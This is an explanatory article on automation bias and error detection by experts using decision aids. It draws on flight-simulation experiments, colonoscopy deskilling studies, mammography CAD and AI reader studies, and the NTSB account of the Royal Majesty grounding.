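# Why some decision aids left experts able to catch the tool's errors and others did not

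## What does it mean for a decision aid to preserve or erode error detection?

A decision aid is a tool that gives an expert information, a warning or a proposed answer while the expert stays responsible for the decision. Examples include software that marks mammograms for a radiologist, the position display on a ship's bridge, a program that takes an accountant through a tax calculation, a package that computes stresses for a structural engineer, and a language model that a doctor asks for a diagnosis. Specialists in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have worried for more than forty years about whether experts can still tell when the computer is wrong.

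A decision aid can improve experts' average results while making its own errors harder to catch. In most cases the tool is right, and the expert does better with it. In the few cases where it is wrong, the expert is the safeguard, but may do worse than a colleague without the aid. An organisation that looks only at its overall score will see an improvement. This side effect is severe with some aids and almost absent with others, so it helps to measure it.

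### The terms

The catch rate is the share of a decision aid's errors that the expert notices and corrects. If a hospital pharmacist's software proposes twenty wrong doses in a year and the pharmacist corrects fifteen, the catch rate is 75 percent. The unaided baseline is how well the same or similar experts do on the same cases without the aid. An aid preserves error detection when the catch rate stays close to this baseline, and erodes it to the extent that the catch rate falls below. If pharmacists with only a reference book would have got nineteen of those twenty doses right, the software has eroded error detection. If they would have got fifteen right, the cases were hard and the software has preserved error detection.

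Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's output instead of searching and judging for oneself, as when a pharmacist accepts a dose without looking at the patient's weight on the same screen. It leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not point it out, such as dispensing two drugs that are dangerous together because no warning appeared. A commission error is doing the wrong thing because the aid recommended it, such as filling an order for ten times the right dose because the software proposed it.

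Complacency means checking an aid less often than its error rate warrants. If dosing software gets one dose in fifty wrong, a pharmacist who looks up only one in a thousand is complacent, though rarely checking a nearly perfect program may be a sensible use of time. Skill erosion is the gradual loss of the ability to do or check a task without the aid, as when a pharmacist who has used the software for ten years can no longer work out a child's dose by hand.

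Automation bias and complacency impair error detection while the aid is in use. They can set in within an hour and, in principle, disappear when the aid is switched off. Skill erosion builds up over months or years and becomes visible when the aid is switched off. To measure the loss during use, researchers have experts work through cases on which the aid is wrong, both with and without it. To measure skill erosion, they take the aid away from long-term users and compare the results with those from before it was introduced.

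A gradual loss of skill can also hide the immediate loss of error detection from using the aid. Once their skill has eroded, experts perform worse without the aid too, so comparing their current performance with and without it may show only a small gap, and the aid will appear to have preserved detection. Distinguishing preservation from erosion requires a baseline from before the aid was introduced or from people who never used it.

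### When an aid helps on average

Suppose the aid is right on a share *r* of cases and adds *g* percentage points of accuracy there. On the remaining cases, where it is wrong, it costs *l* points compared with the unaided baseline. The change in average accuracy is *r*·*g* − (1 − *r*)·*l*, so the aid helps on average only if

*r*·*g* > (1 − *r*)·*l*.

Suppose the loss *l* is large, at 25 points, so that experts who would have got 80 percent of the cases the aid gets wrong right on their own now get 55 percent. If the aid is right nine times in ten, it has to add only about 2.8 points on the other cases to keep overall accuracy the same (25 × 0.1 / 0.9). If it is right seven times in ten, it has to add about 10.7 points, and at 99 percent it has to add only a quarter of a point. The more reliable the aid, the less its average results reveal about error detection, because experts could become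 nearly useless as a check on a very good aid and the overall score would barely change.

The rule counts every error equally, but a missed tumour and an unnecessary second scan do different amounts of harm, so anyone applying the rule to real decisions would have to weight them accordingly. It also treats *g* and *l* as fixed, but people probably check less as an aid gets more reliable, in which case *l* grows with *r*.

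### A simulated flight with a fallible monitor

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment on the loss of error detection while an aid is in use. The design and full totals come from *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes on a desktop program that imitates the monitoring work of airline pilots. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a point on a map, and responded when a gauge went into the red.

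Half of the participants also had an automated monitor that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned this group that the monitor could miss events or give wrong directives, and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Participants could therefore catch any error by glancing at the gauges and map on the same screen. Of the 100 events, the monitor was right on 88, gave no message on six, and on the other six gave a directive that the gauges or map contradicted.

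| Events | Number | Mean correct, no monitor | Mean correct, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor right | 88 | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| No message | 6 | 5.82 | 3.56 |
| Wrong directive | 6 | about 6 | 2.08 |
| All events | 100 | 83.68 | 88.67 |

Students using the monitor missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. (The discussion in the NASA report lists the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65 percent, but the report's averages give 59.) The aided students also followed 65 percent of the wrong directives. One participant followed none of them, and almost a quarter followed all six.

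According to the abstract of the published paper, the unaided group outperformed the aided one on the monitoring task. That is true of the events on which the monitor failed, but over all 100 events the aided group scored five points higher. The break-even rule accounts for this difference exactly. The monitor raised scores by 12.7 points where it was right (*g*) and lowered them by about 52 where it was wrong (*l*), so the overall gain was 0.88 × 12.7, or 11.2 points, minus 0.12 × 52, or 6.2. With the same *g* and *l*, a monitor that was right less than about 80 percent of the time would have made the students worse overall. The loss figure somewhat favors the unaided group, which had no wrong directives to follow and so could hardly fail on those six events, and the unannounced events are therefore a cleaner comparison.

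The questionnaires only partly support the explanation that the students trusted the monitor too much. On average, they guessed that it announced 81 percent of events, when the true figure was 94, yet they followed it anyway. Students who agreed more strongly that the monitor let them off-load responsibility tended to have followed more wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66). But they answered afterwards, so some may have been accounting for mistakes they knew they had made. Although the students paid less attention to the gauges, they tracked the target no better and found the task no easier.

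Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a companion experiment in which airline pilots, rather than students, received a false engine-fire message during a simulated flight. The experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators of fire. Virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine, then stated on a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. The experiment had no unaided group, so it can't establish how much of the error the aid caused, but it does make it hard to attribute the students' behaviour to inexperience. In medicine, the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes the same split in a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct computer advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

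### Why practice disappears where it matters most

The argument about the slow loss appeared earlier, in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Bainbridge was writing about industrial plant operators who had once controlled a process by hand and now watched a computer do it. She argued that designers automate whatever they can specify and leave the operator the rest, which usually means watching for faults and taking over when one occurs.

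Taking over from an automated system is harder than the old manual job was. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than average, but manual skill fades without use, and people learn how the process behaves only by working with it and seeing the results. Monitoring is just as hard. Bainbridge, drawing on earlier experiments, concluded that a person can keep paying attention to a display on which very little happens for only about half an hour. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

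Bainbridge argued that if a plant installed a computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no independent standard for checking its decisions and can judge only whether they look acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". She also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated system are former manual operators who rely on skills they already have, and that their successors will never acquire those skills. A test in the first year will not detect this problem. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the most spending on human training.

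In a short paper, Bainbridge reasoned from other people's experiments and did not measure how fast skill declines. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later reflection based on case studies, concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable and that the ironies remained. Case studies can't provide a rate of decline either.

Colonoscopy clinics can measure how well doctors detect polyps unaided by switching off the detection software and continuing to count polyps. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a before-and-after study in which doctors' unaided detection of adenomas, the polyps that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent of procedures after the software came into routine use. Sánchez grades this as a signal, not a demonstrated effect. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate lost skill from changes in the patients or anything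 else that happened over the same period.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, deliberately removed the software. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with it, and the researchers counted how often each found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 percent to 39.5 with the software, then fell to 36.3 after it was removed. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the last figure was indistinguishable from the first. The rate for the six experienced doctors barely changed (28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 percent). The trial therefore found no skill erosion, but it was a weak test for a loss that takes years. Most of the doctors did only about a hundred procedures with the software, and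 three of the less experienced did 25 or fewer after it was removed. The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) found that the studies it covered seldom raised deskilling and had not tested for it systematically over time.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Accident reports are useful for explaining how error detection failed. An investigator with recordings and interviews can reconstruct what the instruments showed, where the crew looked, and which check would have revealed the fault. But a collection of accidents cannot be used to calculate how often detection fails, because it includes only failures, and nobody counted the crews who noticed the same fault and corrected it.

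Voluntary incident reports fill part of that gap. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, recommends using the reports in its national database to identify hazards and accident precursors, but advises against using them for distributions or trends, because many events go unreported and investigators do not verify most of the reports. Case studies of a single workplace can follow people for years, which experiments almost never do, and may be the only practical way to watch skill erode. However, there is usually no similar workplace without the aid for comparison.

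The best way to measure the catch rate is an experiment in which the researchers know beforehand which outputs are wrong. Medical researchers call these experiments reader studies when experts interpret the same images with and without the software, as in mammography research. However, in their systematic review *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found that few studies tested automation bias statistically against a control condition. They also found the bias in single tasks where checking the answer was complicated, typically diagnosis, so boredom from watching a quiet display cannot fully explain it.

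Experiments are also artificial. In the simulated flights the monitor was wrong on 12 events in 100, far more often than a good commercial product would be, which should have kept the students on their guard. But no one's life depended on the gauges, which may have made them less careful. Nobody can say which of these distortions is larger, so the size of an effect in a laboratory is a poor guide to its size at work. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex workplaces, go further and doubt that experimental data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. Their doubt seems too strong for a radiologist reading one image at a time, but more plausible for a control room.

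Randomised trials in ordinary practice avoid much of this artificiality, but they normally report only the average effect. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, with 685 patients, polyp-detection software raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent, a large benefit to patients. That increase is the net result, *r*·*g* − (1 − *r*)·*l*, so it doesn't show the loss on polyps the software failed to flag unless the investigators examine those polyps separately. Sánchez finds that the evidence for benefit comes from randomised trials and the evidence for harm from smaller or weaker studies. Part of that imbalance may be real, but part of it arises because trials normally measure the average effect.

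## Why do radiologists miss cancers that the computer leaves unmarked?

Breast screening programmes X-ray healthy women every year or two, and a specialist called a reader decides from each mammogram whether to recall the woman for further tests. Screening finds cancer in roughly five women in a thousand. Many cancers are faint, and readers overlook some that they can see when they look at the films again. Manufacturers designed computer-aided detection to reduce these oversights, and US regulators approved it in 1998.

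The software analysed a digitised copy of the films and marked every spot that looked suspicious, without judging whether it was cancer. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied one product, R2 ImageChecker, in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. In an earlier evaluation, the software had marked around 90 percent of cancers. It also placed an average of two marks on each case, nearly all of them false because nearly all screened women are healthy. Readers were told to examine the films in the usual way before looking at the marks. If they had kept all their first findings, the marks could only have added to them, and a missing mark would have done no harm.

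### Sixty cases with and without the marks

In an earlier British trial, 50 readers each judged 180 cases both with and without ImageChecker. The software's marks did not significantly change sensitivity (the share of women with cancer whom readers recalled) or specificity (the share of healthy women they did not recall). But the software had failed on only about 16 of the trial's 60 cancers, too few to show what readers do when it fails. Alberdi and colleagues therefore assembled 60 new cases, 30 of them cancers, with a high proportion of software failures. ImageChecker had correctly marked 10 of the cancers, marked only the wrong places on 11, and left no mark on 9.

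Twenty readers from the earlier trial judged these cases with the computer's marks. Nobody told them that the software would do worse than before. They recalled only 52 percent of the cancers. This surprised the researchers, who asked 19 other readers to judge the same films without marks to find out whether the cancers were just hard to detect. Those readers recalled 68 percent.

| Type of case | Number | Correct with marks | Correct without marks |
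|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, no mark | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Healthy, false marks | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no mark | 18 | 94% | 88% |

The largest gap was on the cancers with no mark. On seven of those nine, at least 18 of the 20 aided readers let the woman go. (The paper gives the unaided group's accuracy over all 60 cases as 81 percent, but its own breakdown works out at 78.)

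The comparison has weaknesses, mostly because the researchers added the unaided group afterwards. They could not assign readers at random, and 12 of the 20 aided readers were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 unaided ones. The others were mostly radiographers and breast clinicians. The software had missed two-thirds of the cancers in the set, about twice its failure rate in the earlier trial. The researchers also classed six of the cancers as probably invisible, based on a review of the films by six senior readers who knew where each cancer was. Without those cancers, the difference was still large, with aided readers recalling 33 percent of the unmarked cancers and unaided readers 54 percent.

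Another problem is that the aided readers recalled fewer women of every kind, including healthy women and women with correctly marked cancers. On unmarked cancers, their odds of recall (the number of women recalled divided by the number not recalled) were 0.31 times those of the unaided readers, compared with 0.47 to 0.58 times on the other four kinds of case in the table. Leaving out the cancers that were probably invisible raises the figure for unmarked cancers to 0.42, which is close to the others. These are rough calculations from rounded averages, but they suggest that a general difference in how readily the two groups recalled women could explain much of the result. Without random assignment, that difference may have existed before anyone saw a mark.

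But leaving out those six cancers may overcorrect. The published percentages imply that the unaided readers recalled about 36 percent of the women with unmarked, "invisible" cancers, three times their recall rate for healthy women without marks, so something on those films seems to have worried them. The aided readers recalled about 6 percent, the same as their rate for healthy women.

### The same readers on both occasions

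An experiment in Seattle avoids the problem of unequal groups because the same 19 radiologists read the same mammograms with and without computer-aided detection, six months apart. Medical Xpress' *Technology can't replace doctors' judgment in reading mammograms* (2006) reports that Stephen Taplin and colleagues drew the cases at random from more than 56,000 screening mammograms instead of hand-picking visible cancers, but included far more women with cancer than any clinic would see.

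The radiologists' overall sensitivity hardly changed. Patient Care's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* reports that they identified 63.2 percent of the cancers that appeared within a year when they read alone, and 62 percent with the software. Their sensitivity went from 82.7 to 83.1 percent on cancers the software had marked, but fell from 37.4 to 30.1 percent on those it had left unmarked. Greater caution in general would have lowered both figures, so the loss seems to come from the missing mark. This seven-point loss is much smaller than the 25-point loss in the British experiment, and probably closer to the true effect.

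Marks can also make radiologists less cautious about recalling women. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003) had 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 cancers missed at an earlier screening. With the software, they identified the cancer in 42.1 percent of their readings of those 31 cases, up from 32.2 percent, although the software had marked only about half of the cancers. But they also recalled 23.9 percent of the healthy women, up from 16.9 percent. The odds of recall rose by about half for women with and without cancer, as would happen if the marks made radiologists more willing to recall women in general but no better at telling cancer from healthy tissue.

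### What the break-even rule gives

Under the break-even rule, an aid helps overall when *r*·*g* > (1 − *r*)·*l*, where *r* is the share of cases it gets right, *g* is the gain when it is right, and *l* is the loss when it is wrong. Among women with cancer in the Seattle experiment, a correct mark raised the detection rate by 0.4 points and a missing mark lowered it by 7.3. The software would therefore have had to mark about 95 percent of cancers for the radiologists to find as many with it as without it.

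The software marked fewer cancers in clinics. Batchelor (2006), in *Breast CAD put to the test in high-volume community practice*, reports that it never marked 34 of 341 cancers in one practice. In another clinic's study, *Screening mammograms* (2006), it correctly marked 86 of 113. The second study still reports a benefit from the software, because radiologists found 105 cancers on their own and eight more after looking at the marks. That method cannot show a loss, because if the radiologists searched less thoroughly when they knew marks were coming, the cancers they missed as a result would already be absent from the 105.

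The British figures look worse for cancers, because the aided readers did nine points worse even where the software was right. That difference could be due to chance, but the figures still show no gain to offset the losses, however reliable the software. The aided readers did better only with healthy women, whom they cleared four to six points more often.

Suppose these differences held in ordinary screening, with five cancers in every thousand women and software that marked 90 percent of them. For every thousand women screened, the marks would prevent 40 to 60 needless recalls of healthy women and cause readers to miss about 0.5 more cancers. The software would look very successful if judged by the number of correct decisions, but anyone who thought a missed cancer more than about a hundred times as bad as a needless recall would reject it. The example depends heavily on the reduction in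 needless recalls, which was not statistically significant overall and did not occur in American clinics.

### Searching less, or taking a missing mark as good news

Alberdi and colleagues considered two ways a missing mark could cause a reader to miss a cancer. Readers who expect the software to mark anything suspicious may search less thoroughly and never notice the cancer. This is the omission error that students made in the simulated flights. Alternatively, a reader may notice a faint abnormality, see that the software has not marked it, and decide that it is harmless. The reader is then treating the missing mark as a diagnosis, which the software was never meant to provide.

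The second kind of reasoning was sensible given the British readers' experience. In the earlier trial, a third of the women had cancer, but only about seven to 13 cases in each set of 60 had no marks. Just one or two of those were cancers, so a film without marks was reassuring. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. Few readers seem to have noticed the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found the marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

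Other evidence suggests that finding the spot is only part of the task. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, describes an analysis of 201 cancers from a later British trial in which a single reader used computer-aided detection. The readers recalled 160 of the women. Of the 41 they did not recall, 16 had a correct mark on the cancer. The readers judged these marked cancers harmless, and the researchers found no pattern in the size, density or number of marks to explain why. Readers can presumably also notice an unmarked cancer and dismiss it.

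Most experiments record only the final decision, so they can't show whether radiologists overlooked an unmarked cancer or saw it and dismissed it because it was unmarked. Making them complete a full search before any marks appear would help with the first problem, but they could still dismiss an abnormality they had found once they saw that the computer hadn't marked it.

### Did the best readers lose most?

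The earlier British trial had found no average effect, but opposite effects on different people can cancel out in an average. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed its data by the difficulty of each cancer and the ability of each reader. They defined difficulty as the share of readers who missed the cancer when reading without the computer's marks. They measured ability as unaided sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is zero for someone who recalls women at random and one for a perfect reader. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

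With the marks, the 44 lower-scoring readers' detection rate for the 45 easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). The six highest-scoring readers' detection rate for the 15 harder cancers fell by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). If this is right, the marks slightly helped ordinary readers find cancers that most readers find anyway, but made the best readers worse at finding the harder ones. The finding would also contradict the manufacturer's labelling, which stated that using the software as directed did not increase the potential for missed lesions.

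Regression to the mean is an obvious alternative explanation. People chosen for a very good score usually do less well the next time, because part of the score was luck. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this unlikely because readers' ability scores did not correlate significantly with their sensitivity. Their argument is not very convincing, because the correlation narrowly missed significance (p = 0.08) and the six best readers did better than the others on the hard cancers when unaided (40.4 percent versus 29.3 percent).

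Those two figures allow a rough test. If the six readers' lead on hard cancers had been pure luck, they should have dropped by 11.1 points in the other round, to about 29.3 percent. They actually dropped by 14.5, to 25.9 percent, which is below the other readers' unaided level and further than regression to the mean should have taken them. But the confidence interval easily includes 11.1, so regression to the mean could still explain the whole effect. The 14.5 points amount to about 13 decisions by six people, and the researchers drew the boundaries between the groups after seeing where the effect appeared. A smaller bias runs in the other direction, because cancers were classed as hard when readers missed them in the unaided round, so they should have looked slightly easier in the aided one. Harm to the best readers is a plausible hypothesis, but testing it requires a new experiment with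 groups chosen in advance.

The reanalysis provides stronger evidence about the software, ImageChecker, which correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 harder ones. It usually missed the cancers that readers also found difficult, where they most needed its marks. A colleague who made different mistakes would have been a better check.

### What happened in American clinics

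Records from ordinary screening avoid the artificial mix of cases in these experiments. In one large collection of US records, seven of 43 clinics installed ImageChecker between 1998 and 2002. Afterwards, their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent, and they carried out about a fifth more biopsies. Their sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, rose from 80.4 to 84.0 percent, but only 156 of the women screened with the software had cancer, so the rise could easily be due to chance. A follow-up through 2006, summarised in NEJM Clinician, covered 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres. By then the harm to healthy women looked smaller, with specificity falling from 91.9 to 91.4 percent at clinics that adopted the software, and sensitivity did not change.

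The third large analysis covered digital mammograms, which had replaced film in many clinics. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and Buist (2015) examined more than 625,000 of them, read by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3 percent with the software and 87.3 percent without it. Specificity was nearly identical, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per thousand women either way. By then, such software processed more than 90 percent of American mammograms, according to NEJM Clinician.

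These averages combine marked and unmarked cancers, so they cannot give a catch rate for the unmarked ones. The most informative comparison comes from the 107 radiologists in the Lehman study who used the software only some of the time. Their sensitivity was significantly lower when they used it. Differences between radiologists cannot explain this drop, although differences between the women or clinics might. We would expect such a drop if the losses on unmarked cancers outweighed the gains on marked ones.

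### Current AI and the same mistake

Current software uses neural networks trained on past mammograms, and usually scores how suspicious an image is as well as marking it. It still misses cancers. In an evaluation described by Imaging Technology News (2025), an AI product working alone flagged 74.4 percent of cancers in standard digital mammograms at a strict threshold, while radiologists had found 88.6 percent. Counting intermediate scores as positive raised the AI's figure to 94.0 percent, but would have meant recalling 41.8 percent of the women.

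Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested what happens when the software suggests an answer. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image is. The researchers wrote a suggested grade for each mammogram and presented it as the work of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

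| Radiologists | Correct grade when suggestion was right | Correct grade when suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* notes that the radiologists never graded the mammograms without suggestions. The figures therefore have no unaided baseline, and some of the drop could come from harder images. Difficulty probably doesn't explain all of it, since very experienced radiologists would then have to grade fewer than half of those images correctly on their own. But that group had only five radiologists, and choosing the wrong grade is not the same as missing a cancer. The size of the effect also seems to vary. In a separate experiment in Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI advice in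 about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

In a British experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten National Health Service readers with a median of 14 years' experience judged 60 cases without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they judged the same cases with a commercial AI product. On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without the AI to 39 percent with it.

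The readers improved on 14 healthy women whom the AI had falsely marked, correctly clearing 39 percent of them instead of 21 percent. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows an example in which six of the ten readers flagged a healthy woman's mammogram when reading it alone, but only two did when the AI had put three marks on it. One possible reason is that each mark came with a score out of 100, and the scores in this example were only 35, 35 and 10. The readers may have been following these low scores rather than overruling the AI.

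Greater caution about recalling anyone could also explain part of both results. If the readers' odds of recalling a woman with cancer had fallen by the same factor as their odds of recalling a falsely marked healthy woman, their sensitivity would have dropped from 71 percent to about 50. It dropped to 39, so the missing marks probably lowered it further. The unaided round always came first, so a change in the readers' habits between rounds can't be ruled out. Familiarity with the films, if it had any effect, should have helped them the second time.

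The eye-tracking data partly support the idea that readers searched less. On cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (brief pauses of the gaze on one place) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that reduced search left lesions undetected, and reports that correct suggestions did not change how readers looked. But a 6 percent drop in fixations seems too small to explain why sensitivity fell by almost half, unless the lost fixations were mainly ones that would have landed on the cancer. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

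An earlier eye-tracking experiment, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), found that radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. On average, they became better at detecting cancer. Focusing on the marked areas is efficient when the marks are right, but it could also lead radiologists to miss cancers elsewhere in the image.

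### How far do these experiments apply to real screening?

Radiologists recall fewer women when cancer is rare, as it is in real screening. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compares decisions on the same 758 examinations, half of them from women with cancer, in ordinary screening and in an experiment without AI. In ordinary screening, readers recalled 61 percent of the women with cancer and 2 percent of the healthy women. In the experiment, radiologists knew or guessed that cancers were common, and they recalled 81 percent of the women with cancer and 33 percent of the healthy women.

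With AI, the radiologists recalled 75 percent of the cancers and cleared 86 percent of the healthy women. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without AI, and found 16 that they had missed without it. By the measure used elsewhere in this section, their error detection got worse. However, the researchers had calibrated the AI to perform like radiologists in real screening, so it may only have moved the readers part of the way back to their normal habits. An experiment with a high proportion of cancers can exaggerate the loss from an aid, because the unaided readers used for comparison are unusually willing to recall women.

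The comparison with an unaided reader can also be unfair to AI in programmes where two people read each mammogram, because the second reader may already see a colleague's opinion, which can be wrong too. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* randomly gave second readers a first opinion from either a person or an AI. The readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong AI opinion as a wrong human one. Only four second readers took part, and their final decisions were less accurate overall after an AI first opinion. Still, the result is evidence against the claim that radiologists always defer more to machines than to people.

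MASAI, the best-known trial of AI in screening, enrolled 105,915 women in Sweden and tested using AI to decide whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. Swedish programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, and the control arm kept this practice without AI. In the other arm, an AI product scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

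Screening found 6.4 cancers per thousand women in the AI arm and 5.0 in the control arm, and radiologists in the AI arm had 44 percent fewer readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. These are cancers that screening missed or that grew afterwards. Their rate was 12 percent lower in the AI arm. The difference could be due to chance, but the result was enough to show that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent in the AI arm and 73.8 percent in the control arm, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both.

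Studies of other arrangements have also had good results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that PRAIM, a non-randomised German study of 463,094 women, detected 6.7 cancers per thousand with AI and 5.7 without it, with slightly fewer recalls. A Korean study, AI-STREAM, is closer to the old computer-aided detection, because a single radiologist read each mammogram with the AI's support. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that detection there rose from 5.01 to 5.70 per thousand without a significant change in recalls. The older software did not achieve such results in clinics. The simplest explanation is that the new software is right more often and finds more of what radiologists overlook, so that *r* and *g* have both risen. That would benefit patients even if *l* had not improved.

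A large loss among the cancers that the AI missed could easily go unnoticed in MASAI's results. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* applied the version of the software used in MASAI to past Norwegian mammograms. The software gave its top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers that screening had found. If the Swedish figures were similar, about 0.65 of the control arm's 5.0 cancers per thousand women would have had a lower score. If a single radiologist, reassured by the lower score, missed half of the cancers that two unaided colleagues would have found in that group, the programme would lose about 0.3 cancers per thousand women. That loss would be hard to see in the trial's totals, because the AI arm found 1.4 more cancers per thousand women than the control arm did.

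The number of interval cancers did not rise, which limits how large the overall harm could be, since a serious loss of detection should eventually raise it. But this count does not isolate the AI's errors. In the Norwegian data, the same software gave the top score to only 45.0 percent of interval cancers, so most of them would have gone to a single reader with a lower score. Some would have been invisible to anyone at the time of screening. Finding out how many a radiologist would have caught without the AI's score would require re-examining the original images.

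MASAI's random assignment allows a better comparison. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the control arm without seeing AI scores. Researchers could run the software on those images afterwards to identify the women it would have scored low, then compare the share of cancers found in that group with the share found among low-scoring women in the AI arm. Any difference could reflect the AI's score, having one reader instead of two, or both. A smaller trial could separate these effects by showing the score to only half of the single readers.

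## Why did a ship with working backup instruments run aground?

The officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* had several instruments that did not depend on the one that failed, whereas a radiologist who doubts the software can usually only look at the same image again. On the evening of 10 June 1995, about 34 hours after leaving Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board, the ship ran onto a shoal 10 nautical miles (19 km) east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. It was 17 nautical miles (31 km) west of where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost business cost about $7 million.

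The main account is *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The NTSB worked from the officers' testimony, the ship's automatic logs and tests of the equipment.

### From a loose cable to a wrong position

An autopilot steered the ship along a programmed route and corrected for wind and current. It took the ship's position from a GPS receiver, which calculates position from satellite signals. The navigator tested the equipment before departure and found nothing wrong. About 52 minutes after the ship left the pier, the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose. The signal returned briefly, then disappeared for the rest of the voyage.

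Raytheon had designed the receiver in the 1980s, before the GPS satellite system was fully operational, so it switched to dead reckoning when it lost the signal. Dead reckoning calculates a ship's position from its last known position and its measured speed and heading since then. It leaves out the sideways push of wind and current. An east-northeasterly wind was pushing the ship off its route, but the calculated position stayed on the route.

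The receiver signalled the change in four ways, none of which alerted the officers:

- It chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch. It stood on a chart table behind a wall, about 15 feet from the bridge console, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995), an interim letter to shipping organisations.
- It displayed the codes "SOL" and "DR" in small letters. All the watch officers knew what these meant, and all testified that they had not seen them.
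- It closed a switch for an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.
- It changed a marker in the data it sent to the autopilot from "valid" to "invalid". The autopilot's software did not read the marker.

The last of these came from a misunderstanding between two companies. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send a blank or frozen position. Raytheon expected that any device using its data would check the marker. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) explained to the electronics industry's standards body that the shared data standard had no agreed way to show that a receiver was using dead reckoning.

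The result was a silent failure, a fault that leaves the aid's output looking normal. The console showed estimated coordinates in the same size and format as satellite coordinates. Officers who work out dead reckoning by hand know that their estimate becomes less certain every hour, so they look harder for the next buoy, but nothing on the console indicated that this ship's officers should do the same.

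### Why the automatic cross-check stayed quiet

The autopilot checked the receiver's position against its own dead-reckoned position and sounded a loud alarm if the two differed by more than 200 metres. But it used the same speed and heading measurements as the receiver's fallback. Once the receiver lost the satellite signal, the autopilot was comparing two nearly identical calculations, which agreed until the ship ran aground on the shoal.

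A check is independent if its data and method do not share the source of the error it is meant to find. The autopilot's check was independent only while the receiver was using satellites, and the officers needed the check when the receiver stopped using them.

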